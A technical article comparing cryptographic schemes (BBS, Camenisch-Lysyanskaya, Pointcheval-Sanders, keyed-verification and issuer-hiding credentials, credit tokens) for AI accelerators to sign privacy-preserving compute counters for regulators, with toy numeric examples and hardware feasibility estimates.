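For example, let n = 7·11 = 77. The squares that share no factor with 77 form a group of 15 elements, so their powers repeat every 15 steps. Let a = 16, b = 4, c = 25, m = 9, s = 2 and e = 7. The right-hand side is then 36. The chip holds the factors of 77, so it can calculate the group's size and find that 7·13 = 91 is 1 modulo 15. It raises 36 to the power 13 modulo 77, which gives v = 71. The verifier checks that 71^7 is 36 modulo 77.

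The verifier must also check that e is long enough. If e = 1 were allowed, anyone could forge a signature by choosing m and s and setting v = a^m · b^s · c.

Using a new prime for each signature is unusual, but it wouldn't be a problem for a chip that signs once a month. To find a 422-bit prime e, the chip would have to test about 150 odd numbers on average.

The operator must disguise v when proving possession of the signature. Documentation from Yivi, a digital identity wallet, includes a randomized form of the signature. In the notation used here, the operator picks a random r and computes v′ = v·b^r and s′ = s + e·r, which satisfy the same equation. In the example, r = 1 gives v′ = 53 and s′ = 9. The operator shows v′ and uses a sigma protocol to prove that it knows e, s′ and the hidden fields.

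This proof has to cover the length of e. The operator can prove the length efficiently because it doesn't know the size of the group and so can't reduce its responses modulo that size. The responses are ordinary integers, and a short response shows that the secret is short. The method is imprecise, so the scheme has to leave a wide safety margin. In Camenisch and Lysyanskaya's example, a 160-bit field needs room for 324 bits.

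In 2002, a 1,024-bit n was considered secure, and a signature on one 160-bit field took about 316 bytes without that margin. With a 3,072-bit n, 256-bit fields and the margin included, a signature would take about 890 bytes. The randomized proof with two hidden fields would take about 1,050 bytes, three times as long as the BBS proof.

### Range proofs from squares

The RSA setting requires these sizes but allows a different kind of range proof. Lagrange proved in 1770 that every non-negative integer is the sum of four integer squares, and a negative number never is. To prove that m is below a limit L, the operator can therefore write L − 1 − m as a sum of four squares, commit to the four roots, and prove that their squares add up to L − 1 − m. If the limit is 33 and the counter is 9, then L − 1 − m is 23, which equals 3² + 3² + 2² + 1².

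The four-square proof doesn't work with the Pedersen commitments used for BBS. In a group of prime order p, it only shows that the difference between the limit and the counter is a sum of four squares modulo p, which is true of every number. For example, if the limit is 32 and the counter is 40, the difference is −8. In a group of 101 elements, −8 is equivalent to 93 = 9² + 2² + 2² + 2², so the verifier would accept the proof.

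Commitments modulo n have the same form, g^m · h^r, but the operator doesn't know the number at which the exponents wrap around. It is therefore committed to m as an integer and not just to m's remainder modulo that number. In the group with 15 elements, an operator who knew the exponents wrap around at 15 could open a commitment to 9 as a commitment to −6.

Someone has to create n without telling the operator its factors. The regulator could do it, since Camenisch and Lysyanskaya allow the commitments and the signatures to use different moduli. The regulator would have to prove to the operator that g is a power of h, because otherwise the commitments might leak information. But a foreign inspector would have to trust the regulator not to give the factors to the operator. Signed-digit range proofs have the same problem.

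The length of a four-square proof hardly depends on the limit. With a 3,072-bit modulus, the proof would take between three and four kilobytes. That is shorter than a sigma-range proof for the fleet's total, but about four times as long as a Bulletproof. A new system would have little reason to choose RSA for its range proofs.

### Two signatures that anyone can randomize

Camenisch and Lysyanskaya replaced RSA with pairings in 2004. In the version of the scheme given by Camenisch and Lysyanskaya (2005), in *Signature Schemes and Anonymous Credentials from Bilinear Maps*, the chip has two secret scalars, x and y. To sign m, it picks a random point U and computes

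(U, U·y, U·(x + x·y·m))

Anyone can turn this signature into another valid signature on m by multiplying all three points by the same random scalar. BBS doesn't allow this, so a BBS prover has to send disguised points and prove how they are related.

However, each additional field adds two points to the signature. A signature on the five-field reading has 11 points, or 528 bytes on BLS12-381, and takes 20 pairings to check.

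Pointcheval and Sanders (2016), in *Short Randomizable Signatures*, reduced the signature to two points for any number of fields. The chip has one secret scalar x and one yᵢ for each field. It picks a random point U and computes

V = U·(x + y₁·m₁ + … + y₅·m₅)

The signature is (U, V). The public key consists of the matching points in G2, X = BP2·x and Yᵢ = BP2·yᵢ, and the verifier checks that

h(U, X + Y₁·m₁ + … + Y₅·m₅) = h(V, BP2)

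In a toy version modulo 101 with two fields, let x = 3, y₁ = 5, y₂ = 8 and the fields be 6 and 9. The sum in brackets is 3 + 5·6 + 8·9 = 105 ≡ 4. If U = 10, then V = 10·4 = 40. Multiplying both by 7 gives (70, 78), which is also valid because 70·4 = 280 ≡ 78.

The public key must stay in G2. Anyone who could move its points to G1 could forge a signature on any record by taking U to be the fixed generator of G1 and V to be X + Y₁·m₁ + … + Y₅·m₅, computed from the moved points. BLS12-381 doesn't permit this move, but some older kinds of pairing do, and Pointcheval and Sanders warn that their scheme is completely insecure with those.

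The verifier could still find the counter in a randomized signature by trying a billion possible values. To prevent this, the operator picks another random scalar t, adds U·t to V, and then multiplies both points by a random scalar. The operator then proves that it knows t and the hidden fields. With two hidden fields, the proof takes 224 bytes, a third less than with BBS. Sums and range proofs work as they do in BBS, because the operator can use the same response for the counter in this proof and in the proof for a Pedersen commitment.

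The chip also does less work, since it needs only a random point and one multiplication, whereas the BBS draft requires seven multiplications for five fields. Saving six multiplications a month hardly matters, though, and Pointcheval and Sanders point out that a BBS signer could also manage with one if it had chosen the fixed points itself and knew how they were related.

The longer keys are a bigger disadvantage. For five fields, the chip stores six secret scalars instead of one, and its public key has six points, or 576 bytes, not counting BP2. If each of the 10,000 chips had its own key, the regulator would store 5.76 megabytes of keys, compared with 0.96 megabytes for BBS. The operator would also compute a pairing for each proof. The regulator couldn't combine its pairing checks, because the results go into the hash that produces the challenge.

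Some cryptographers distrust both schemes because their security rests on assumptions that, according to *Reassessing Security of Randomizable Signatures* (2017), essentially restate that nobody can forge a signature. Pointcheval and Sanders concluded from a new analysis in that paper that both are about as secure as several other pairing-based schemes.

### Giving the verifier the secret key

The verifier needs the pairing only because he doesn't know the secret scalars. If he knew x and the yᵢ, he could compute V from U and the fields and compare it with the V he received. V would then be a message authentication code (MAC), a value that someone checks by recomputing it with a shared secret key. This MAC is algebraic, meaning that it suits sigma protocols. Credentials based on such MACs are called keyed-verification credentials.

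In 2014, Chase, Meiklejohn and Zaverucha built credentials on the same formula for V, and Pointcheval and Sanders's signature is in effect the publicly verifiable version of their scheme. BBS also has a secret-key version. The usual verifier compares two pairings, but a verifier who knows SK can multiply Abar by SK and check that the result equals Bbar.

Without pairings, the chip can use an ordinary elliptic curve with 32-byte points. In *Revisiting Keyed-Verification Anonymous Credentials*, Orrù (2024) improves both schemes and calls the new versions µCMZ and µBBS. By his formulas, a µBBS proof with two hidden fields takes 256 bytes, but he notes that µBBS needs a slightly larger curve to be as secure as µCMZ. The messaging app Signal already uses credentials of the µCMZ family for private groups, and the Tor network uses them to distribute its unlisted entry points.

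In these systems, the organization that issues the credential also checks it, so it has no reason to forge one. With a compute counter, the chip issues the reading and the regulator checks it. The two would have to share a secret key, so the regulator could forge a reading with any count.

Suppose a treaty inspector publishes readings as evidence that a company's fleet exceeded 10^13 units, and the company replies that the inspector invented them. If the readings were authenticated with a secret-key scheme, other governments can't tell who is right, even if they get the key, because the inspector could have used it to forge the readings. With BBS, only someone who had the chips' secret keys could have produced valid readings, and the inspector shouldn't have those keys.

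The company could also benefit from a leak. If an official gave it the keys, it could forge low readings for every chip, so the regulator's key store would be worth stealing. If several states verified the same chips with the same keys, each would have to trust all the others not to leak them. Each chip could instead make a separate MAC for each state, using a different key each time. That would protect the states from each other's leaks, but none of them could prove a violation to the rest.

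A smaller problem is that the operator can't check a MAC without the secret key, so a malicious chip could use a slightly different key for each reading as a hidden mark. To rule this out, the chip has to prove to the operator that it used the agreed key, which takes a few more multiplications.

A domestic regulator might accept a secret-key scheme because it trusts itself not to forge readings, and an operator might prefer proofs that the regulator can't use to convince anyone else. But for parties who distrust each other, saving a few pairings isn't worth losing evidence that a third party can check.

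### An allowance instead of a counter

All of these schemes let the operator prove afterwards how much its chips did. The regulator could instead issue an allowance in advance and let the operator draw it down. The IETF draft on Anonymous Credit Tokens specifies such a system for web services, using a keyed version of BBS. Applied to compute, it would work as follows:

1. The operator picks a random serial number k and sends the regulator a commitment to it. The regulator signs the commitment together with the allowance, for example 10^13 units. The result is a token.
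2. To spend some units, the operator reveals the amount and k. It proves that it has a valid token with that serial number and that the remainder is not negative. It also sends a commitment to the remainder and a new hidden serial number.
3. The regulator checks the proof and makes sure that nobody has used k before. It then signs the new commitment, which becomes the operator's next token.

The regulator never sees the balance. Even with unlimited computing power, it can't link a spend to earlier ones unless the amounts or timing reveal the operator's identity.

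Suppose the operator spends 967,680,000,000 units at a time, enough to run 1,000 of the example's chips for 28 days. After ten spends, 323,200,000,000 units remain. An eleventh would leave −644,480,000,000, so the operator couldn't make the proof.

The operator proves that the remainder is not negative by committing to each of its bits, as in sigma-range, but uses a different method to show that each bit is 0 or 1. For each bit, it makes an honest proof for the true value and fakes one for the other by choosing that proof's challenge first, as the verifier could in the Schnorr example. The two challenges must add up to the hash, so the operator can choose only one freely and can fake only one proof. With 44 bits, the whole spend proof takes 6,112 bytes.

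An allowance limits the chips only if they can't run without it. With each spend, the regulator could issue a licence for that many operations, and the chips would count down and stop at zero. The chips would then need to check signatures instead of making them, but they would still need a tamper-resistant counter. The draft also lets the issuer return unused credits, but the regulator would have to know how much the chips had used, so the chips would still have to sign their counters.

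The privacy also differs because each spend reveals its amount. This is harmless if hundreds of operators use the system and the regulator can't tell them apart. If there is only one operator, the regulator can add up the spends and get the total that the counter design was meant to hide. The operator could avoid this by always spending its whole allowance, even when it needs less.

In the basic version, only the issuer can check a spend. A February 2026 working version of the IETF draft adds a variant that uses pairings on BLS12-381 and lets anyone check a spend. Other states could then verify that every spend came from a valid token, but they would still have to trust the issuer not to create extra allowances for its own companies. A companion draft, *Privacy Pass Issuance Protocol for Anonymous Credit Tokens* (Schlesinger and Meunier, 2026), specifies how to issue and redeem the tokens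 through Privacy Pass, a framework for anonymous tokens on the web.

Au, Susilo and Mu designed BBS+ in 2006 for k-times anonymous authentication, in which a group member can use a service anonymously up to k times. Anyone can identify a member who exceeds the limit. The Anonymous Rate-Limited Credentials in the draft by Yun and colleagues also limit the number of uses, but they are keyed-verification credentials, so only the issuer can check them.

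A credential with 10,000 uses could enforce the limit of 10^13 units if each use stood for 10^9, slightly more than a chip in the example performs in 28 days. This would suit a fleet of identical chips that always run at full speed, but a chip that was idle for half the month would still consume a full use. Anonymous Credit Tokens avoid this waste because the operator can spend any whole number of credits.

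### The schemes compared

The sizes in this table are for the five-field reading with two hidden fields, without a commitment or a range proof. The exception is Anonymous Credit Tokens, whose proof includes a 44-bit range proof. The RSA figures assume a 3,072-bit modulus, and the secret-key schemes use 32-byte points. "Multiplications" means multiplications of a point by a scalar.

| Scheme | Chip's work per signature | Signature (bytes) | Proof (bytes) | Pairing needed | Who can verify |
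|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBS, current draft | 7 multiplications | 80 | 336 | Yes | Anyone |
| BBS+ | 7 multiplications, a random scalar | 112 | 368 | Yes | Anyone |
| Camenisch–Lysyanskaya, RSA | A new prime, 7 exponentiations modulo n | about 890 | about 1,050 | No | Anyone |
| Camenisch–Lysyanskaya, pairings | 10 multiplications, a random point | 528 | 656 | Yes | Anyone |
| Pointcheval–Sanders | 1 multiplication, a random point | 96 | 224 | Yes | Anyone |
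| µCMZ | 1 multiplication, a random point, a proof for the operator | 64 | 320 | No | Holders of the secret key |
| µBBS | 6 multiplications, a proof for the operator | 64 | 256 | No | Holders of the secret key |
| Anonymous Credit Tokens | None, because the regulator signs | 64 | 6,112 | No | The regulator; anyone in the pairing variant |

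## Producing the signature inside an accelerator

No accelerator is known today to support the arithmetic needed to sign its own counter with BBS, but the calculation is small. The harder problems are getting the true count to the signer and persuading manufacturers to put an uncertified algorithm into their most sensitive hardware.

### What accelerators can sign today

Nvidia's H100 already signs reports about its own state. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (Gu, Stephen and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs the process from patents, presentations and the open-source part of the driver. Nvidia burns a unique identity key into each chip's fuses. At startup, fixed boot code authenticates the first firmware, measures certain security fuses and derives a second key, the attestation key, from the measurements. The identity key signs a certificate for the attestation key, and a chain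 of five certificates leads up to Nvidia's root. The attestation key then signs a report with 64 records, each with a hash of a piece of firmware or configuration.

That description does not include a count of operations. NVIDIA's *GPU Claims*, which documents the results of checking such a report, likewise covers certificates, firmware and drivers.

NVIDIA (2025) lists one hash function, SHA-384, and one elliptic curve, P-384, for its network cards and data-processing units. The H100 very probably uses the same curve for its reports. P-384 is a standard curve for ECDSA signatures, but it has no usable pairing, so it can't support BBS.

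The main open design, CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra*, has the same limitation. It specifies a root of trust for data-centre CPUs, GPUs and other accelerators, which is a small security block inside the larger chip that holds the chip's identity keys and attests to its firmware. wolfSSL's *Caliptra*, a page from a cryptographic software vendor, lists the required algorithms as elliptic-curve cryptography, RSA and several post-quantum schemes. None of these sources lists a pairing-friendly curve.

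Recent work on Caliptra has aimed to make it resistant to attacks by quantum computers. ABI Research reports that the hardware code released in October 2025 includes an accelerator for the post-quantum signature ML-DSA-87. Adding BBS would work against that goal, since a quantum computer could forge BBS signatures.

Hardware for the BBS curve, BLS12-381, exists elsewhere. *A Low-Power BLS12-381 Pairing Crypto-Processor for Internet-of-Things Security Applications* (2022) presents what it calls the first custom chip for this curve.

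### What a BBS signer has to compute

To sign the five-field reading, the chip needs:

- two hashes, one for the domain and one for e
- six multiplications of fixed points, one for each field and one for the domain
- one inversion, of SK + e modulo p
- one multiplication of B, which is different for every reading, by that inverse.

The accelerator never computes a pairing, because only the verifier needs one. Its only operation in the slower group G2 is a single multiplication when it first generates its public key.

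The six fixed-point multiplications can share most of their work. A processor normally multiplies a point by a 255-bit number by going through the bits, doubling a running total at each one and adding the point whenever the bit is 1. For a sum of six products, it can go through all six numbers together, doubling the total only once per bit position and adding one of 63 stored points, which are the possible sums of the six fixed points. The stored points take up about six kilobytes.

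*Combining Decentralized IDentifiers with Proof of Membership to Enable Trust* (2023) gives a formula for this method, a generalization of Shamir's trick. For ℓ products, the cost relative to a single multiplication is

(2^(ℓ+1) − 1) / (3·2^(ℓ−1))

With ℓ = 6 this is 127/96, so six products cost about as much as 1.3 separate ones.

### How long a reading would take

Nobody seems to have published a measured time for a BBS signature on a microcontroller or security processor. *Combining Decentralized IDentifiers with Proof of Membership to Enable Trust* estimates its BBS times for a small networked device from operation counts. The times in this section also have to be estimated that way.

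*Design and Implementation of Certificateless Cryptography for IoT Applications* (Fares, Wang and Bakiras, 2023) describes the design of a simple hardware module for BLS12-381 and its simulation on a laptop. One multiplication in G1 took 7.72 million clock cycles with the plain bit-by-bit method and 4.84 million with their fastest method, which does the doublings and additions in parallel. The signature times below are estimates from these counts, and the pairing is included for comparison.

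| Operation | Clock cycles | At 10 MHz | At 100 MHz |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBS signature, seven separate multiplications | 33.9 million | 3.4 s | 0.34 s |
| BBS signature, six of them combined | 20.5 million | 2.1 s | 0.21 s |
| Pairing | 36.8 million | 3.7 s | 0.37 s |

The combined version uses the slower bit-by-bit method, and its last multiplication does an addition at every bit so that its running time doesn't depend on the secret. The estimates leave out the hashes and the inversion, which add little.

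A better design would be much faster. The module by Fares and colleagues would take 0.408 seconds to compute a pairing at 90 MHz, while they report 0.038 seconds for the custom chip from 2022. If multiplications speed up by the same factor, that chip could make a BBS signature in about 35 milliseconds.

Software should also be fast enough. A point multiplication that does a doubling and an addition at each of 255 bits takes about 5,900 multiplications modulo the curve's 381-bit prime. On a 32-bit processor, each of those takes about 300 single-word multiplications. At ten cycles per single-word multiplication, seven point multiplications take about 120 million cycles, or 1.2 seconds at 100 MHz. *JEDI* (2019), an encryption system for networked devices, runs BLS12-381 on the Cortex-M0+, one of ARM's weakest processors, with the slowest routines rewritten in assembly. That processor lacks an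 instruction for wide multiplications, so it would take longer than this estimate.

These figures could be wrong by a factor of ten without affecting the conclusion, because the chip signs only once every 28 days and the accelerator can keep working during signing. The meter can copy the count into a separate register at the end of the period and continue counting.

### Keeping the key secret

The operator has the chip in its building and can measure it while it signs. Most of the calculation needs no protection from the operator, who knows all the fields and can compute B. The calculation involves the secret key only when the chip hashes it to get e, inverts SK + e, and multiplies B by the inverse.

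The textbook way to invert a number is Euclid's algorithm, a series of divisions. The number of divisions depends on the input, so the time taken reveals something about SK + e. The operator knows e because it is half of the signature, and could use the timings of many signatures to narrow down SK.

A safer method uses Fermat's little theorem, which implies that the inverse of x modulo a prime p is x^(p−2). The chip performs a sequence of squarings and multiplications that depends only on p, which is public. In the toy signature, where SK + e = 17 and p = 101, it would compute 17^99 modulo 101, which is 6. For the real curve, this takes at most 508 modular multiplications, about 4% of the work of one point multiplication.

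Constant timing doesn't hide the chip's power consumption or radio emissions. Caliptra's threat model includes attacks that measure either one, and CHIPS Alliance strongly recommends countermeasures without requiring them. A meter that signed one reading per period would help, because the operator would have only 13 signatures a year to measure.

The hash that produces e protects chips with poor random numbers. Looker and colleagues add that it also protects against some of the best known attacks on the scheme and makes signing easier to test. But it worsens one physical attack, in which an operator could disturb the chip's power supply after the chip has calculated e but before it calculates B.

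Suppose such a glitch changes the counter in the toy example from 9 to 10. The chip outputs (37, 10), a valid signature on the wrong count. The operator then asks for the same reading again without the glitch and gets the correct signature, (90, 10). Both signatures have e = 10, so the operator can subtract their A values to get 37 − 90 ≡ 48 (mod 101), which is what one unit of the counter contributes to A. Subtracting 48 nine times from 90 leaves 62 (mod 101), and (62, 10) is a valid signature on a counter of zero, because 62·17 ≡ 44 (mod 101), which is B without the counter's term.

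If the chip picked e at random, the two signatures would almost certainly have different values of e, so the operator couldn't combine them but would still have the false signature from the glitch. The best defence is probably for the chip to recompute e and B from the stored fields and check that A·(SK + e) = B before it releases anything. This roughly doubles the work but needs no pairing, since the chip knows SK.

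### Getting the count to the signer

The counter must reach the signer without passing through software that the operator controls. On an Nvidia GPU, the server normally reads and writes control registers through a memory window called BAR0. If the driver read the counter there and sent it to the signer, the operator could edit the driver and get any number signed.

A Caliptra block has a similar weakness when other code on the chip uses it as a signing service. It has no way to check whether the firmware requesting a signature read the counter or made the number up. For its most valuable secrets, Caliptra's threat model assumes that the attacker controls all the replaceable code on the chip, including Caliptra's own. Under that assumption, no firmware can be trusted to relay the count, so the chip needs a direct hardware connection from the counter's register to the signer.

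The signer itself should also fill in the chip identifier, firmware measurement and model. The server would only request a reading and pass on the regulator's random number for the period.

A weaker but cheaper arrangement lets the manufacturer's firmware read the counter. The H100 has several small security processors that run only firmware signed by Nvidia. In confidential-computing mode, which protects a customer's work from the server's owner, the GPU also hides most control registers from the server. Gu and colleagues point out that signed firmware can still have bugs. The regulator could use the firmware measurement in the reading to reject versions with known faults.

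Nvidia designed these protections for a cloud customer who distrusts the cloud company. It assumed that nobody opens the chip package, and the protections aren't meant to stop an attacker from shutting the system down. Both choices suit a compute counter less well. For example, an operator with 10,000 chips can afford to destroy a few to extract a key.

### BBS in the chip

If the counter is trustworthy, the most direct design is for the chip to make the BBS signature. At the end of the period, the signer reads 967,680,000 from the meter, adds the other four fields, and computes (A, e). The operator receives the signature and the fields, checks them, and makes a committed disclosure of the counter for the regulator.

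The regulator has to trust only the meter, the chip's BBS key and the manufacturer's certificate for that key. The chip could derive the BBS key from a secret it already has, since the draft's key generation accepts a label for deriving separate keys from the same secret material. The chip could then use its attestation key to sign a certificate for the new public key, linking that key to the existing certificate chain.

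CHIPS Alliance intends manufacturers to adopt Caliptra's code without modification, so a manufacturer that wanted to add BBS would have to maintain its own version or persuade the consortium to include it. The manufacturer could instead run BBS as firmware on the separate control processor that accompanies Caliptra, and have Caliptra attest to that firmware. The BBS key would then be outside the vault that hides Caliptra's own keys from software.

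Certification is another obstacle. US federal agencies generally have to use cryptographic modules validated under FIPS 140-3, whose approved signature algorithms include ECDSA, RSA and ML-DSA but not BBS. In slides, CHIPS Alliance (2025) advertises Caliptra as ready for NIST's algorithm tests and capable of passing its module tests. A validated module may contain an unapproved algorithm, but for certification purposes that algorithm provides no protection, and it can't share keys with the approved ones. The chip would therefore need a separate BBS key, and a federal regulator might need an exemption to rely on the readings.

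Caliptra's threat model likewise treats an algorithm as providing no security if it lacks NIST approval or has a strength below 128 bits. BBS meets neither requirement. Looker and colleagues put the strength of BLS12-381 at around 117 bits in one passage and closer to 126 in another. Even 2^117 steps is far more than anyone can compute, so the shortfall matters more for certification than for the security of a compute counter.

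The chip could also sign each reading with its approved key. That would help an inspector who is allowed to see individual readings, but not a regulator who receives only proofs.

### A service that reissues the reading

The chip could keep its ordinary key while another machine makes the BBS signature. The chip signs the five fields with ECDSA, and the operator sends the record to a service run by, for example, the manufacturer. The service checks the signature, the certificates and the firmware version, then signs the same five fields with its own BBS key. The operator then uses the BBS signature as if the chip had made it.

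A similar arrangement already exists for attestation. NVIDIA runs a remote attestation service and services that supply firmware reference values and certificate status. According to Intel, its own attestation service forwards evidence from a GPU to NVIDIA's, receives a signed token, and embeds it in the token it issues. A service for compute counters would return a BBS signature instead of a signed token.

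The regulator also has to trust the service, because anyone with its BBS key could invent readings for any chip. The service also sees every counter. Operators might accept this if a domestic manufacturer ran the service, since they still wouldn't have to show the counters to the regulator. An operator with foreign chips would be giving its usage data to a company in another country.

A trusted execution environment in the operator's own data centre could do the same job without sending the counters anywhere. The regulator would check which program the environment runs before accepting its BBS key. That replaces trust in a company with trust in the processor, and researchers have repeatedly broken such environments. A dedicated security processor would probably be harder to attack, but the operator would have to install one and the regulator would have to certify it.

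### A signed commitment

The chip could also sign a commitment, as the electricity meters do. It commits to the count of 967,680,000, signs the commitment C and the visible fields with its ordinary key, and gives the operator the count and the random scalar. The regulator checks the signature and adds C to the other chips' commitments.

This design needs no pairing, so the commitment doesn't have to use BLS12-381. Pedersen commitments, sigma-range and Bulletproofs all work on P-384, which Nvidia's root-of-trust hardware already supports, as most other root-of-trust hardware probably does. The manufacturer would only have to add two point multiplications, and the existing circuit in many chips could probably do them. A commitment on P-384 takes 49 bytes and its signature 96, so 10,000 readings take 1.45 megabytes.

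Certification is also easier, because an approved algorithm guarantees that the record came from the chip, although the commitment itself is not an approved algorithm. If the manufacturer later switched to ML-DSA, a quantum computer could no longer forge the signature, but an operator with a quantum computer could still open C as a smaller count.

The regulator trusts the same things as when the chip itself produces BBS signatures. The operator still has to trust the chip's random scalar or supply one itself, and the operator can't hide which chip signed.

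Reissuing can remove that last drawback. If the commitment uses the BBS curve, a service can check the chip's signature on C and then issue a blind BBS signature on the committed value, using the IETF draft on blind signatures. The service never sees the counter, but the regulator still has to trust the service not to invent readings. Both steps are well understood, though nobody seems to have proposed combining them for compute counters.

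### A proof about the ordinary signature

Finally, the operator could do all the new work. The chip signs the plain record with ECDSA, and the operator keeps the record and signature secret. The operator then uses a general-purpose proof to show that it has a record with a valid signature under a certified key, and that the counter in the record is the value in a commitment C. The regulator adds up these commitments as before.

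With a general-purpose proof system, the signing hardware stays as it is, and no third party sees the counter or can forge readings. The regulator instead has to trust the proof system and the circuit that describes the check. A mistake in the circuit could let a false record through. Somebody also has to write that circuit, which must cover SHA-384 and P-384 arithmetic, and the proof takes far more computation than a BBS proof.

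The format of the record affects the amount of work. An 80-byte reading fits into one SHA-384 block, but a report with 64 hashes of 48 bytes each would need about 25. A manufacturer could therefore help by giving the counter its own short record, even if it keeps its current signature algorithm.

### Which route suits chips already sold

All these designs require a trustworthy meter and the manufacturer's certificates. The table shows what each one adds.

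| Route | What else the regulator must trust | Who else sees the counter | What somebody must build |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBS in the chip | Nothing | Nobody | BBS in the signer and a certified BBS key |
| Reissuing by a service | The service and its key | The service | A server that checks and signs |
| Reissuing in an enclave | The enclave's processor | Nobody, unless the enclave fails | A program that the regulator can inspect |
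| Signed commitment | Nothing | Nobody | Two point multiplications in the signer |
| Proof about the ordinary signature | The proof system and circuit | Nobody | A circuit for the signature check |

None of them works on today's chips, because no accelerator is known to sign its operation count. Reissuing by a service is probably the closest to working. Nvidia could update the H100's firmware to include the counter in a signed report, and only Nvidia could do this, since the chip rejects firmware that Nvidia hasn't signed. The report format may already allow raw values like the counter. *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing*, from Nvidia, shows that signed measurements from a network card can include raw values, such as a 32-bit status word, as well as hashes. Everything else the service needs is server software. A proof about the ordinary signature would need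 the same firmware update, and could replace the service later if operators objected to showing it their counters.

Nvidia could in principle add BBS or commitments too through a firmware update, since the H100's security processors are programmable. But this would put new cryptographic code next to the chip's most sensitive keys, where a bug could endanger more than the counter.

An enclave might avoid the firmware update. In confidential-computing mode, the GPU's driver runs inside a protected virtual machine and exchanges encrypted messages with the GPU. Software approved by the regulator could run in the same virtual machine, read the counters over that channel and sign them with BBS. However, the operator controls what runs in the virtual machine, so the regulator would have to approve all the privileged software there. The operator could also switch the mode off and reset the GPU. When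 Gu and colleagues wrote in 2025, the H100's software didn't support this mode across several GPUs, so this approach couldn't be used for large training runs.

No update can give an old chip a direct connection from the counter to the signer, or a counter that survives a power cut. Ansari suggests adapting existing counters for domestic regulation in the near term, where operators cooperate, and using enclosed guarantee processors where more assurance is needed. Reissued readings fit the first case. Signed commitments need little extra hardware, which is another reason to prefer them for new guarantee processors, unless operators must be able to hide which chips are reporting without relying on a service.

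## Hiding or recognising the chip that signed

A BBS proof hides the signature, but the regulator needs the signer's public key to check the proof. For identity cards, the key reveals little about the cardholder, because one government signs for millions of people. Looker and colleagues liken the provers to a group whose members all hold valid signatures under the same public key. If each of 10,000 chips signs with its own key, every group has one member, and the regulator can match this month's proof to last month's.

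Ordinary credentials have a milder version of this problem. *Compact Issuer-Hiding Authentication, Application to Anonymous Credential* (Sanders and Traoré, 2024) gives the example of someone who reveals roughly where she lives by proving her age with a credential from her town hall.

The counters stay hidden whether or not a proof reveals the chip's key. But if keys are visible, a verifier can track hardware, such as which chips are new, which have disappeared and which now belong to another company. If a cloud provider sent such proofs to its customers, two customers could compare keys and find out that they had used the same machines.

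### One key for a product line

The simplest way to hide which chip signed is for the manufacturer to put the same BBS key into every chip of one model. A proof then reveals only the model.

However, anyone who extracts the key from one chip can forge a reading for any chip that shares it. An operator could use the key to replace all 10,000 readings with zeros. The regulator could only stop accepting the key, which would also disqualify every uncompromised chip of that model until the manufacturer installed a new key. Researchers have extracted attestation keys from deployed processors, so designers should assume that this will happen.

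Sharing each key among fewer chips limits the damage from a stolen key. If 100 chips share each key, the example fleet has 100 keys, and someone who steals one can replace at most 1% of the readings, provided the regulator accepts no more than 100 readings per key. But each proof then narrows the signer down to 100 chips.

### Hiding the key in a list of approved keys

Issuer-hiding credentials let every chip keep its own key. The operator proves that the signing key is on an approved list without revealing which one.

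It could do this with the method that Anonymous Credit Tokens use for bits, which is to make a real proof for the real key and fake a proof for every other key on the list. Each key would add at least a challenge and a response, which together take 64 bytes. With 10,000 keys, one proof would take at least 640 kilobytes, and the fleet's 10,000 proofs would take at least 6.4 gigabytes.

In 2021, Bobolz, Eidens and colleagues found a way to keep the proof the same length however long the list is. Applied to chips, it works as follows:

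1. The regulator makes a new key pair, signs the public key of every approved chip, and publishes these signatures as its list.
2. The chip signs its reading as usual.
3. The operator proves in zero knowledge that it knows a chip's public key, the regulator's signature on that public key, and a signature on the reading that is valid under it.

This resembles the range proof with signed digits, where the verifier also signs every permitted value in advance. The statement to prove is more complicated here because the hidden public key is part of the check on the reading. The key is also a point rather than a scalar, so Bobolz and colleagues used a different signature scheme, by Jens Groth, that can sign points. Sanders and Traoré give the proof's length on BLS12-381 as 688 bytes, plus 32 bytes for each field that needs a response.

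The regulator's signature on a chip's key doesn't expire, so after the regulator removes the chip from the list, the operator could go on using the old signature unless the new list is signed with a new key. Making a new list key for each reporting period avoids this problem. Xie, Song and Cai (2025), in *Achieving Flexible and Secure Authentication with Strong Privacy in Decentralized Networks*, claim that the revocation method in the 2021 scheme has a similar flaw. In that scheme, the issuer gives each credential a number and signs the two ends of an interval of valid numbers. If the issuer later revokes a credential, its holder can keep the old interval and prove that her number lies in it.

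### A shorter proof with a secret list key

Sanders and Traoré cut the 688 bytes to 224 by modifying the Pointcheval–Sanders signature. In their version, all chips share a value x, and chip j has its own secret yⱼ. The regulator's check uses the sum of all the keys on the list, so it is the same whichever chip signed. The operator sends an extra point, Z, that cancels the keys of the chips that didn't sign.

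Suppose, modulo 101, that x = 3, three chips have the keys 5, 8 and 12, and the first signs a single visible field, 9. If U = 10, then V = 10·(3 + 5·9) = 480 ≡ 76. The regulator picks two secrets, a = 2 and b = 4. It publishes S = a = 2 and, for each chip, Tⱼ = a·(yⱼ + b), which gives 18, 24 and 32. The operator picks the random scalars r = 7 and t = 5 and computes

U′ = 10·7 = 70

V′ = 76·7 − 70·5 = 182 ≡ 81

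Z = 2·5 + 9·(24 + 32) = 514 ≡ 9

The regulator adds the three keys and 2b to get 33. It then computes 3 + 9·33 − Z/a, which is 43 modulo 101, and checks that 70·43 ≡ 81. If the second chip had signed the same field with U = 10, and the operator had picked t = 32, the operator would have sent the same three numbers.

For a passport with 13 fields, three of them visible, Sanders and Traoré estimate that making the proof takes 3.6 milliseconds on a laptop and checking it takes the same. They give 6 and 9 milliseconds for the 2021 scheme. But by their formulas, their list for 10,000 chips with five-field readings takes about 9.6 megabytes, compared with 3.4 for the 2021 scheme.

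A more serious drawback is that the regulator needs a and b to check the proof, and anyone who knew them could choose Z so that a made-up reading passes the check. Each state would therefore need its own list and its own proofs, as with signed digits.

### Versions for BBS

*Issuer Hiding for BBS-Based Anonymous Credentials* (Katz and Sefranek, 2025) brought issuer hiding to BBS. Even an attacker with unlimited computing power can't work out who signed, but the verifier still needs a secret list key. *Constant-Size Issuer Hiding for BBS Credentials via Randomizable Keys* (Flamini, Friedrichs and Lehmann, 2026) removed that key while keeping the proof's length independent of the list. Their scheme multiplies the signer's public key by a random scalar r and adapts the signature to match.

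The algebra for this is short. If A·(SK + e) = B, then

(A/r)·(SK·r + e·r) = B

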